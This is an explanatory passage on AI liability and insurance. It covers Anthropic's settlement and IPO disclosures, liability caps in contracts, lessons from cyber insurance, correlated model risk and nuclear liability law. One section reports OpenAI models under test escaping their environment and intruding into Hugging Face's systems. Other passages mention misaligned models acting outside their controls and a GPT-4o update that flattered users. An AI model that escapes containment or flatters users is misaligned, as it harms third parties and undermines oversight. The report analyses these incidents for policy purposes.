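Accounts differ on how much insurance paid. CSIS describes Anthropic as paying from its own balance sheet, which suggests insurers paid nothing. But Insurance Journal cited an unnamed person who said the company was "partly" using its own funds for potential settlements. A year later, Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, described a settlement that Anthropic's insurance "didn't fully pay for". The last two accounts imply insurers paid something, but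 neither gives an amount.

CSIS calls the gap between developers' liabilities and their insurance "roughly an order of magnitude". The clearest figures show a factor of five, but they compare Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with OpenAI's $300 million of insurance. The gap could be much larger if OpenAI loses its lawsuits, or smaller if it wins them.

Prevention would have been cheap. The settlement came to about $3,000 per book, while a new copy usually costs less than $50. The judge had ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, so buying them would probably have avoided most of the liability. A lawyer who asked where the books came from could have found the problem, but testing the finished model for dangerous abilities would not have. An insurer might have refused such a claim, because liability policies commonly exclude harm that a customer causes on purpose.

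### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. Anthropic warns in it that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might have enough capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Insurers might also lack the necessary expertise (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Anthropic adds that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

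We can't tell from these warnings how likely Anthropic thinks such an incident is. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly so that investors can't later sue them for hiding those risks, which encourages them to include even remote ones. But they also want people to buy the shares, which gives them a reason to play risks down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger considerably in the filing to look like a normal company.

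The prospectus also shows why a lack of insurance might not hurt Anthropic much in an ordinary lawsuit. Mowshowitz reports that the company had $131 billion on hand and third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. At that rate, the entire settlement equals about eight days of revenue, though Anthropic was much smaller when it agreed to pay it. The filing also shows a loss of about $81 billion for the first half of the year, but Mowshowitz attributes this to an accounting rule that applied when Anthropic's shares rose in value. A company this rich has little more reason to insure a $300 million loss than the retailer with the refund assistant had to insure $200 errors.

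Anthropic may need much of the $131 billion to pay for computing power, on which it has committed to spending about $800 billion. People injured in a catastrophe might therefore have to compete with Anthropic's suppliers for whatever money was left.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. A useful entry in that prospectus would be the amount of insurance and other money available to pay injured outsiders.

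### Captives, reserves and investors' money

Companies that can't buy enough insurance can self-insure by setting aside their own money. The simplest way is to keep a reserve in the bank. A more formal way is to set up a captive, an insurance company that mainly insures its owner. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and social media risks, according to CSIS.

Insurance Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive insurer and had considered setting aside investors' money. In an undated job advertisement for a *Head of Insurance and Risk Management*, OpenAI says the job includes leading "the evaluation of captive insurance structures" and studying whether they are feasible. This suggests OpenAI had not yet settled on a captive when it wrote the advertisement.

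Suppose a developer puts $500 million into a captive and then loses a $1.5 billion lawsuit. The captive pays $500 million and the developer pays the other $1 billion. Because the developer owns the captive, it is $1.5 billion poorer, just as it would have been without one. CSIS calls a captive a "balance sheet partition" for this reason. A captive does keep managers from spending the money on something else, and it can buy reinsurance. If this one had bought $200 million of reinsurance, outside reinsurers would have covered that much of the loss.

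Saving for a rare, large loss works no better for a developer than for the retailer facing a possible $50 million claim, and pooling helps only a little. Suppose five developers each have a 1-in-100 chance a year of owing $10 billion. If each paid its expected loss of $100 million a year into a shared fund, they would need 20 years to collect $10 billion. Frontier developers are too few for such a pool to work well, and a new kind of hacking or an adverse court ruling could cause losses for several of them at once.

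A developer's investors share its losses. A pension fund with 1% of its savings in the developer's shares loses only 0.5% of those savings if a lawsuit halves the share price. But shareholders normally don't have to contribute more if the company runs out of money. New investors could rescue it, but they might be least willing just after a disaster. OpenAI had raised $60 billion by October 2025, according to Semafor. That was 200 times its reported insurance, but it had raised the money to build AI, and any it had already spent on computers and salaries couldn't pay a claim.

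### How contracts pass losses to customers

A developer can also reduce what it owes through its contracts. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and Anthropic and other developers offer similar terms. Claims over copyright and other intellectual property are an important exception. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to pay a customer's losses if someone sues the customer over such a claim.

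Suppose the retailer pays a developer $30,000 a year for the model behind its assistant. The table shows roughly what the retailer could recover under such terms, assuming the developer was at fault and the contract has no other relevant conditions.

| What happens | Retailer's loss | Most it can recover from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| An artist sues because the model copied a picture | $200,000 | $200,000 |
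| The assistant makes a false statement about a competitor, which sues | $200,000 | $30,000 |
| The assistant recommends a dangerous use of a product, and many people are injured | $50 million | $30,000 |

In the last case, the retailer recovers 0.06% of its loss. If its general liability policy has the broad ISO exclusion for generative AI, it may get nothing from its insurer. A retailer worth $5 million would go bankrupt and leave most of the injured people's losses unpaid.

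The injured people never agreed to the retailer's contract, so the cap doesn't stop them from suing the developer directly. They would have to prove that the developer was legally responsible, which could be difficult if the retailer wrote the assistant's instructions. The developer might also have a contract that requires the retailer to reimburse it for such claims, but by then the retailer would probably have no money left.

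The cap is defensible because the developer charges $30,000 and can't watch how every customer uses its model, whereas the retailer can decide whether its assistant should give product advice. Making the retailer liable encourages it to choose carefully. But the cap also applies to faults in the model, which the retailer can't repair. A better contract would make each company liable for the part it controls. The developers that Munich Re insures already do something similar when they guarantee their models' error rates, but their models have much narrower jobs.

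CSIS reports that even large customers often accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because so few companies sell frontier models. It also quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, which found in 2025 that most businesses face standard clauses that shift liability away from the large AI companies.

The copyright promise instead moves risk from customers to the developer. If publishers sued 10,000 of a developer's customers over similar outputs, and each case cost $100,000, the developer would owe $1 billion. Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which have no maximum payment. These protect small customers better than a capped promise would, as long as the developer can pay, but they give the developer the accumulation risk that worries insurers. The settlement with the authors also did not end Anthropic's copyright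 risk. The prospectus still warns of liability on a novel legal question, according to ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their environment and entered the systems of the model host Hugging Face. Testing normally reduces the risk to a developer's customers, but this test harmed an outside company before there was a release to approve.

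The company whose systems were entered bears the first costs of an intrusion, whoever was at fault. It has to find out what happened, replace passwords and keys, and perhaps inform its own customers. Cyber insurance often covers these costs. If they come to $2 million and the policy has a retention of $250,000, the company pays $250,000 and its insurer pays $1.75 million. Both can then try to recover their money from the developer.

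The liability limits in the developer's customer contracts normally wouldn't apply, because the victim's claim doesn't arise from buying a model. But the victim may have to prove that the developer was careless, for example by showing that it ignored known weaknesses in its test environment, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's records. The EU's new Product Liability Directive wouldn't help the victim much, because it exempts products not yet on the market.

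The developer's insurance might not cover the loss either, although that depends on policy wording that companies rarely publish. General liability policies don't usually treat data as property. Errors and omissions policies mainly cover mistakes in services for clients, and the victim of an escaped test is not a client in that sense. Cyber policies often cover the policyholder's liability for a breach of its own systems, but here the developer's model breached someone else's. A policy for a released AI agent might exclude models still under development. A developer that wants cover for testing should ask its insurer to include it explicitly.

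If the victim can't prove that the developer was careless, the victim and its insurer bear the full $2 million, even though only the developer could have contained the model. Since the intrusion, some members of the European Parliament have wanted a liability law that covers testing, which could change this.

The risk continues after testing ends. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models now write much of its code and increasingly perform its research, and that misaligned behavior in this work could lead to models "operating outside of our intended controls", as quoted by Nolan. Insurance that covered only released products would not cover this risk.

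### Whether liability makes developers more careful

A developer without insurance pays for its own mistakes, so it should have more reason to prevent them than one whose insurer pays. This incentive works well for losses the developer can afford. The $1.5 billion settlement gave every AI company a reason to check where its training data came from, although it isn't evidence of how many did.

As with the retailer worth $5 million, the incentive weakens once a loss exceeds everything the company owns. Suppose a developer has $100 billion and faces the two risks in the table. In each case, a safeguard would halve the chance of the loss.

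| | Large lawsuit | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm | $1.5 billion | $1 trillion |
| Chance per year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $150 million | $1 billion |
| Developer's share of that | $150 million | $100 million |
| Value of the safeguard to everyone | $75 million | $500 million |
| Value of the safeguard to the developer | $75 million | $50 million |

A $200-million-a-year safeguard against the catastrophe would be well worth the money, but a developer that considered only its own liability wouldn't buy it. It would instead spend up to $75 million to avoid the lawsuit, even though the expected harm from the catastrophe is nearly seven times as large.

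Commercial pressure makes this worse. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that delaying or restricting a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position. At revenue of $16.8 billion a quarter, losing 5% of one month's sales would cost $280 million. That loss would be immediate and easy to measure, while the benefit of more testing would be a small change in an unknown probability.

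Selling this developer a $300 million policy wouldn't solve the problem, because the insurer would pay the same $300 million for the lawsuit as for the catastrophe. Its expected payout would be $30 million a year for the lawsuit and $300,000 a year for the catastrophe, so it would put nearly all its effort into preventing lawsuits. It would care much more about catastrophes if the policy limit were in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but private insurers are unlikely to offer that much without government help.

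Developers have other reasons to be careful. Their shareholders would lose future profits as well as the company's existing money, and their staff would have to live with the results. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. That duty lets its directors pay for a safeguard that liability alone wouldn't justify, but it doesn't require any particular safeguard or give injured outsiders a right to compensation.

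## Cyber insurance: whether insured companies became safer

Insurance for AI is too new to show whether insured companies become more careful. Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking, data theft and computer failures, has existed since the late 1990s and faces many of the same difficulties. Its supporters once expected it to improve security across the economy. Insurers have made money from it, but there is much less evidence that it has made successful attacks rarer.

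### When insurance encourages prevention

Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, distinguish precautions that reduce the size of a loss from those that reduce its probability. Backups reduce the size of a loss. A company that can restore its files in a day has less to insure, so backups substitute for insurance. Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, makes a break-in less likely. Precautions of this kind can either substitute for insurance or complement it. Which they do depends on whether insurers monitor the precautions and reward them with lower premiums, according to a later paper by Ehrlich and Yong Yin quoted in The Incidental Economist's *How many self insure?*

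An insured company saves money by adopting a safeguard if:

*fall in premium + fall in the losses it pays itself > cost of the safeguard*

Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock its files and demand payment. An attack would cost $5 million, so the expected loss is $100,000 a year. A safeguard costing $30,000 a year would halve the chance of an attack. The company can also buy a policy that covers any loss above the first $500,000, on which the insurer would expect to pay $90,000 a year in claims. If claims are 60% of premiums, as in the retailer's example, the premium is $150,000 a year.

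| The company's insurance | Fall in premium | Fall in its own expected losses | Does the safeguard save it money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $50,000 | Yes |
| Premium ignores the safeguard | $0 | $5,000 | No |
| Premium falls by 20% | $30,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| Premium falls in line with expected claims | $75,000 | $5,000 | Yes |

In the last row, the safeguard is worth $80,000 to the company, more than it would be worth without insurance, so insurance and prevention are complements. In the second row, the policy removes the company's reason to buy a safeguard it would otherwise have bought.

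*On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell, 1982) compares insurers that have information about their customers' behavior with insurers that don't. An insurer that can't tell whether a company has the safeguard, as in the second row, can't reward the safeguard with a lower premium. It can only make the company pay more of each loss. Here the safeguard would pay for itself only if the company bore more than $3 million of the $5 million loss, which would leave the policy covering less than half.

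### From data breaches to NotPetya

The first cyber policies offered narrow protection and very low limits, according to CSIS. The market grew after 2002, when California began requiring companies to tell residents about thefts of their personal information, and the victims began to sue. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 study in which the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs, $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach, and $170,000 on notifying people. Insurers focused on breaches partly because the law had produced some data about them. Meanwhile, the Insurance Services Office wrote endorsements that excluded digital losses from general liability policies, much as it has now done for generative AI.

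In October 2012, the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. The hope was that insurers would learn from their claims which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them. Insurers could also update their requirements every year, while a new regulation might take many years to pass. The plan depended on companies paying lower premiums if they took more care, as in the last two rows of the table.

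In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. It caused about $3 billion in insured losses, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* The drugmaker Merck claimed $1.4 billion, mostly for tens of thousands of damaged computers and lost production, under property policies that did not mention such an attack. This was silent cover, which many companies now have for AI. Western governments blamed Russia's military for NotPetya, and Merck's insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded warlike acts. New Jersey courts sided with Merck, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024.

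Schwarcz and Wolff report that many cyber insurers now exclude state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure. These exclusions limit what insurers could lose in another attack like NotPetya, but they don't make anyone's computers harder to attack.

### Ransomware and the requirements that followed

Ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, which insurers had not expected. They doubled or tripled premiums for many customers, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* attributes the high losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, which few insurers had considered a cyber risk. The pandemic can't be the whole explanation if the rise began in 2019.

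According to CSIS's summary of an argument by Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers arguably financed cybercriminals by routinely reimbursing ransoms. If an insured company pays $1 million because its insurer will reimburse it, the criminals can spend that money attacking a company without insurance. A study that compared only insured and uninsured companies would miss this harm, because it would count the second attack as a loss in the uninsured group.

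After the surge, insurers increasingly required MFA and software that monitors each computer for intruders. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could have reduced the surge by agreeing on such requirements earlier. When cover is cheap and plentiful, an insurer that demands better security can lose the customer to a rival that doesn't.

Kenneally (2025), in *Artificial Insurance*, says companies adopted multi-factor authentication much faster once insurers required it. This is evidence that insurers can change what companies do, but not that they reduced attacks. Kenneally also notes that insurers and security specialists still don't agree on which controls work, after trying for at least ten years. Regulation may also have caused any improvement, since regulators became more active after a highly visible attack on a major American oil pipeline, according to Tufts Now's *As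 AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026).

Comparing companies with and without MFA has the same weakness as comparing certified and uncertified AI agents, since careful companies are more likely to use MFA. An insurer could get better evidence by requiring MFA as policies come up for renewal. Companies that renew in January would have to adopt it six months before similar companies that renew in July, and the insurer could compare the two groups' claims over those six months. If the requirement cut the share of companies with a claim in that period from 1.5% to 1%, the insurer would need about 7,700 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few insurers have that many comparable customers renewing in each of those months, so several might have to combine their records.

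Car insurers have separated the effect of monitoring from the care that drivers already took. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites an American study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer once the monitoring began. It worked because the insurer could see how people drove instead of relying only on what they reported.

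### Why insurers found it hard to reward security

Cyber insurers have traditionally relied on long questionnaires to assess a company's security. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts, and an attacker needs only one of them. A technical inspection might find those accounts, but it costs money and annoys customers, who can go to an insurer that asks for less. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that most insurers therefore base premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so better security earns little or no discount. CSIS accepts much of this criticism, saying cyber insurers "priced risk without disciplining it", but still wants insurers to play a larger role in governing AI.

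Insurers also learned less than they could have from the attacks they covered. An insurer often supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation, partly because communications with a lawyer can be kept out of court. Dark Reading's *Breach Response Shift* reports that outside lawyers requested 49% of the investigations by the security company CrowdStrike. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) argues that this confidentiality makes it harder for companies to learn from attacks and prevent new ones. When investigators do write a report, lawyers often tell them not to mention "best practices in information security", according to The Stack.

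A report might reveal, for example, that attackers got in through a server the company had neglected to update. The insurer could use that finding to warn its other customers, but people suing the company could use it to prove negligence. Keeping the report secret lowers the cost of the lawsuit but makes further attacks more likely.

The evidence for this comes largely from interviews. For *Lessons Lost* (2023), Woods, Böhme and colleagues conducted 69 interviews with experts, studied the commercial relationships between insurers and investigators, and checked their findings in an online workshop. Their research is good evidence of how investigations work, but it can't show how many attacks companies would have prevented if lawyers had been less involved.

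### Trout's reply

Trout (2026) responds to Schwarcz and Wolff in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, first published on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. Trout is a research fellow at AIUC but finished the underlying research, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, before joining and without AIUC funding. Trout is also the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, so these three sources are not independent support for insurers as private regulators.

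Trout agrees that insurance can make companies careless and that insurers sometimes find lawyers a better investment than safety. But cyber insurers have improved, and some now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from cloud companies, instead of relying on a yearly form. This could move them from the second row of the table to the third or fourth, provided they adjust the premium when a scan finds a problem.

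Trout also argues that even crude premiums can help, because a premium that rises with a company's activity discourages it from taking on too much risk, even if the premium doesn't reflect how carefully the company works. This depends on how the insurer measures activity. Revenue is a poor measure, because a company that connects 1,000 more machines to the internet pays nothing extra until its revenue grows. Charging an AI company by the number of tasks its agents perform would track its activity more closely.

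Trout cites insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums they pay out in claims, as evidence that they price cyber risk well overall. The ratio was only 32.4% in 2017, despite NotPetya. But Merck claimed under property policies, so that figure excludes the largest disputed loss from NotPetya. A low loss ratio is also weak evidence of good security. If claims rise from $60 million to $80 million while premiums double from $100 million to $200 million, the ratio falls from 60% to 40% even though losses have grown by a third.

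Trout's strongest argument is about when insurers have both the means and the motive to reduce harm, which requires a great deal of money at stake. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention. Insurers that specialize in one industry tend to do better, as do mutuals, which their policyholders own. Clear liability rules also help because they leave less to gain from legal maneuvering.

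The insurer also has to benefit from what it spends on safety. Suppose a $10 million research project would cut the industry's cyber claims by $50 million. An insurer with 5% of the market would save only $2.5 million and wouldn't fund it, but one with 40% would save $20 million. Cyber insurers could have shared the cost, but they treated their data as a competitive advantage.

Research on pollution insurance fits Trout's view that the size of the risk matters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews studies in which insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies less careful or helped only slightly. Insurance against major accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, appears to have reduced the harm from them.

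### Fire insurance and anesthesia

Fire insurers had a much easier job than cyber insurers. They could see whether a house was made of brick or wood, and the material did not change between inspections. They also had more reason than homeowners to encourage brick, because a homeowner who builds in brick gets none of the benefit to the houses on either side, while an insurer that covers the whole street gets most of it. Trout credits fire insurers in 18th-century Philadelphia with encouraging brick construction and better firefighting equipment.

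Fire insurers had help from governments. CSIS describes how fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896 to write safety codes. The codes have no legal force until state and local governments adopt them. Most do, partly because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its code. Once the codes are law, a property owner can't avoid them by finding a less demanding insurer, whereas a company with weak cyber security often could avoid security requirements that way.

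Anesthesia is a closer match to cyber insurance, because insurers had to find out what was going wrong. As premiums rose, malpractice insurers worked with the American Society of Anesthesiologists to collect confidential files on closed claims. Doctors studied the files for common causes and used what they found to write better procedures. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, anesthesiologists who adopted the procedures paid 15% to 25% less for insurance.

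| | 1970s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from anesthesia | 1 in 10,000 patients | 1 in 100,000 patients |
| Share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage | 56% | 32% |

That is a fall from 100 deaths per million patients to 10. The claims project does not account for all of the fall, because monitoring equipment and drugs also improved during those years. The second row is weaker evidence than the first, because the share of severe claims would also fall if patients made more claims for minor injuries.

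Anesthesia shows that insurers can help reduce harm, as Trout argues, and it supports Schwarcz and Wolff's account of what went wrong in cyber insurance. Malpractice insurers shared the details of their customers' mistakes and gave discounts to customers who learned from those mistakes. Cyber insurers mostly kept such details from one another, and often never got them from their own customers' lawyers.

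### What carries over to AI

Many AI failures are accidents, which gives AI insurers one advantage over cyber insurers. Nobody is trying to make the retailer's assistant get a refund wrong, so a safeguard that works this month has a good chance of working next month. When there is an attacker, as in prompt injection, AI insurers face the same problem as cyber insurers. Criminals will look for whatever the required safeguards don't block, so last year's claims may be a poor guide to this year's.

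The technology also changes a lot during a one-year policy. If the length of the tasks agents can complete alone keeps doubling every four months, it will grow eightfold over that year. A customer might also move its agent to a new model several times. Quarterly tests like AIUC's would catch some of these changes, but a questionnaire filled in at the start of the policy would soon be out of date.

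AI is making cyber insurance harder too. CSIS cites a Gallagher Re analysis that found the typical time between when a software flaw is disclosed and when attackers use it fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. A company that installs updates once a month might have seemed careful in 2018 but could now be exposed for weeks. CSIS also quotes William Altman of CyberCube, which models cyber risk, as saying that the cost of paying a team used to limit which victims were worth attacking. Small companies may therefore lose the protection of being unprofitable to attack.

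Most of the security measures that cyber insurers require were not designed for AI failures. Kenneally compared 11 of them with 15 kinds of AI threat and estimated an average gap in protection of about 78%, based on expert judgment rather than insurance claims. For example, multi-factor authentication does not stop a hiring tool from discriminating or a model from copying a picture.

Older security measures still matter when someone breaks into an AI system. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those companies lacked access controls for their AI systems. This suggests that insurers should ask about access controls, but it doesn't show how much the controls help. If companies without a breach lacked them just as often, the 97% figure would be no evidence that they help.

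AI insurers have few past losses to learn from, but Trout points out that they can test AI systems cheaply, which was not true of many earlier technologies. Insurers still need records of real incidents, though, to learn which safeguards other companies had when something went wrong.

### Proposals for reporting incidents

In 2022, twenty years after California's breach law, Congress passed a law requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to the government. Schwarcz and Wolff think Congress could have done this two decades earlier if officials hadn't expected insurers to collect the data. They don't want governments to repeat that mistake with AI. Most of what is known about AI failures comes from voluntary reports, lawsuits and incidents too visible to hide, so the record probably misses many failures that companies could keep quiet.

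*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes several ways to collect more:

- Companies would have to disclose severe AI incidents, as American listed companies already do for major cyber incidents.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, would run a voluntary database of anonymous reports. The model is NASA's system for reporting aviation safety problems, which protects the identity of pilots who report their own errors.
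- Insurers would pool their claims data. Large cyber insurers began doing this in 2021 through a company called CyberAcuView.
- Insurers could also demand a proper technical report before settling a major claim, so that lawyers couldn't keep the cause from them.

CSIS also proposes a two-track database at NIST, which it calls the cheapest of its four recommendations. Pooling data should be easier for AI insurance than for cyber insurance, because much of the data is less sensitive. An insurer can reveal how often a model invents facts without helping hackers or exposing anyone's personal information.

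Companies will still have reasons not to report incidents. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to report serious incidents, but Schwarcz and Wolff note that it limits the penalty to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer that expected its report to lead to a $500 million lawsuit might decide to pay the penalty instead. A voluntary reporting system has to promise confidentiality to get honest reports, but the more it keeps confidential, the less it helps an injured person trying to prove what happened.

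A count of incidents also means little without a measure of use. If reports about AI agents rise from 200 to 600 a year while the number of tasks grows from 2 million to 20 million, the rate falls from 100 per million tasks to 30. To judge a safeguard, researchers also need to know how many companies had it and suffered no incident. A government database of failures would not include those companies, but insurers have records of them because every customer fills in an application, whether or not it later makes a claim.

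## Nuclear liability and proposals for insuring AI catastrophes

Better incident records would help insurers price frequent losses. They would help much less with a serious fault in a foundation model that thousands of companies use, which could cost an insurer more than decades of ordinary claims.

### Why a shared model defeats pooling

Return to the insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a claim in any year, and suppose each claim costs $1 million. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. The capital it needs depends on how far the total might stray from that figure. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the yearly loss on one policy, *n* the number of policies, and *r* the correlation between any two of them (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always lose together). The standard deviation of the average loss per policy is then:

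*s × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r)*

The 1/n term comes from each customer's own luck, and it shrinks as the insurer adds customers. The rest comes from whatever the customers have in common. It approaches *r* as the insurer grows, so adding customers can't remove it.

| Number of policies | Independent (r = 0) | Slightly correlated (r = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10s | 0.24s |
| 10,000 | 0.01s | 0.22s |
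| 1,000,000 | 0.001s | 0.22s |

If claims on different policies have a correlation of 0.05, 10,000 policies spread risk about as well as 20 independent ones. In the example, this correlation raises the standard deviation of total claims from about $10 million to about $220 million, which is more than twice the expected total.

Even a correlation of 0.05 could hide the risk of a disastrous loss. Suppose every customer uses the same model, which has a serious fault once in 200 years on average. In an ordinary year 84 customers make a claim, and in the year of the fault about 3,240 do, so the long-run average is still 100 claims a year. If claims average $1 million and the insurer pays out 60% of its premiums, it collects $167 million a year. The fault costs it $3.24 billion, or more than 19 years of premiums. The insurer also has a 78% chance of going 50 years without such a fault, so its own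 records would probably make the business look safe.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes several ways a foundation model could affect many companies at once. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had begun to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. A developer can also retire a model that many businesses rely on. A new model that is better at hacking can raise the risk for everyone even if it has no defect.

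Each large developer runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and most companies that build on these models keep a backup from another developer. Both practices reduce the correlation. A backup works well when a model goes offline, but does little when the model keeps running and gives wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch.

An insurer could also limit how many of its customers use each model. If it divided the 10,000 policies equally among four models with independent faults, the standard deviation would fall by half. But three developers supply most of the market, and an attack that worked on every model would still hit all the customers. CSIS concludes that a pool of customers on one model amounts to "one large insured rather than a thousand small ones". Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the only new insurability problem among the boundary cases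 they examined.

### How the Price-Anderson Act pays for a nuclear accident

Nuclear power posed a similar problem in the 1950s. An accident was unlikely but could be enormous, insurers had no past claims to learn from, and electricity companies refused to build reactors without a limit on their losses. Congress set one in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and has since extended the Act to the end of 2065.

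The Act makes reactor owners assume all liability for nuclear damage to the public and give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation. In return, it caps what they owe. The table uses figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and, for premiums, the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

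| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, for an average premium of about $1.5 million per site in 2025 | $500 million per site |
| Payments after an accident | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, in equal shares | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion |
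| Anything above the cap | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

Reactor owners pay the $15 billion only after an accident exhausts the private insurance, and no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. Collecting the full amount would therefore take more than six years.

The Congressional Research Service explains that Congress would have to approve any payment above the cap and that the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from. After a $50 billion accident, the owners would be protected from further claims, while the victims would have to wait for Congress to decide whether to cover the remaining $34 billion or so. CSIS nonetheless says that the federal government stands behind both industry layers, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats the government as the third layer.

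The largest test came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC reports that insurance money was available by the time the governor recommended evacuating pregnant women and families with young children. Adjusters advanced evacuees money for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't spend, and evacuees returned several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action over economic losses.

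The insurers paid about $71 million in total, including legal costs, or about half of the $140 million of private cover then available. Although the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003, the payments are good evidence that the first layer can pay quickly. No accident has ever reached the second layer, so nobody knows how smoothly collecting 95 assessments would go.

### Whether the cap is a subsidy

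Critics of Price-Anderson argue that the cap subsidizes nuclear power by sparing owners the full cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The cap for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion, roughly half that amount.

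If a reactor has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of a $100 billion accident, the expected harm is $1 million a year. With liability capped at $16.3 billion, the industry bears $163,000 of that. Victims bear the other $837,000 unless Congress shifts some of it to taxpayers.

Supporters of the Act reply that it gives victims a secure source of money, which ordinary lawsuits might not provide. They have a point, because removing the cap would not make the industry pay the whole $100 billion. An owner worth $10 billion would go bankrupt, and without the second layer its competitors would owe nothing. The Act therefore subsidizes owners but also collects money that victims might otherwise never receive.

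*Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that the system has earned the government modest revenue. This revenue is weak evidence that the guarantee is cheap, because no accident has come close to the cap.

### What nuclear insurers do before an accident

The American Nuclear Insurers policy covers injuries, property damage and some environmental cleanup outside the owner's business. Its $500 million limit applies to the whole life of a site, so a large claim would leave less for later ones. Owners also need at least $1.06 billion of insurance to stabilize and clean up the site itself, a requirement the NRC added after Three Mile Island.

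Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by its members, sells that second kind of cover. According to AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, NEIL employs nuclear engineers and has a department that helps members prevent losses. If NEIL runs short of money, it can charge each member up to ten times that member's annual premium. NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014) for a plant in South Texas, for example, has a premium of $4.785 million and allows an extra charge of up to $47.85 million. NEIL had never made such a charge when AM Best reviewed it in 2024, but because it could, every member has a reason to care how the others run their plants.

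Trout gives insurers part of the credit for a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents at American plants, but government inspectors were also at work, so we can't tell from the fall how much the insurers contributed. The insurers' early estimate of how often serious incidents would occur is more impressive. They put it at about 1 in 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude, while a government report of the time put it at 1 in 20,000. For today's 95 reactors, that is the difference between an incident about every four years and one about every 210 years.

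This suggests that insurers can price a rare risk with very little claims data if they study the technology closely. Nuclear insurers had an advantage that AI insurers lack, because reactors change little in the months after an inspection.

### A layered plan for AI

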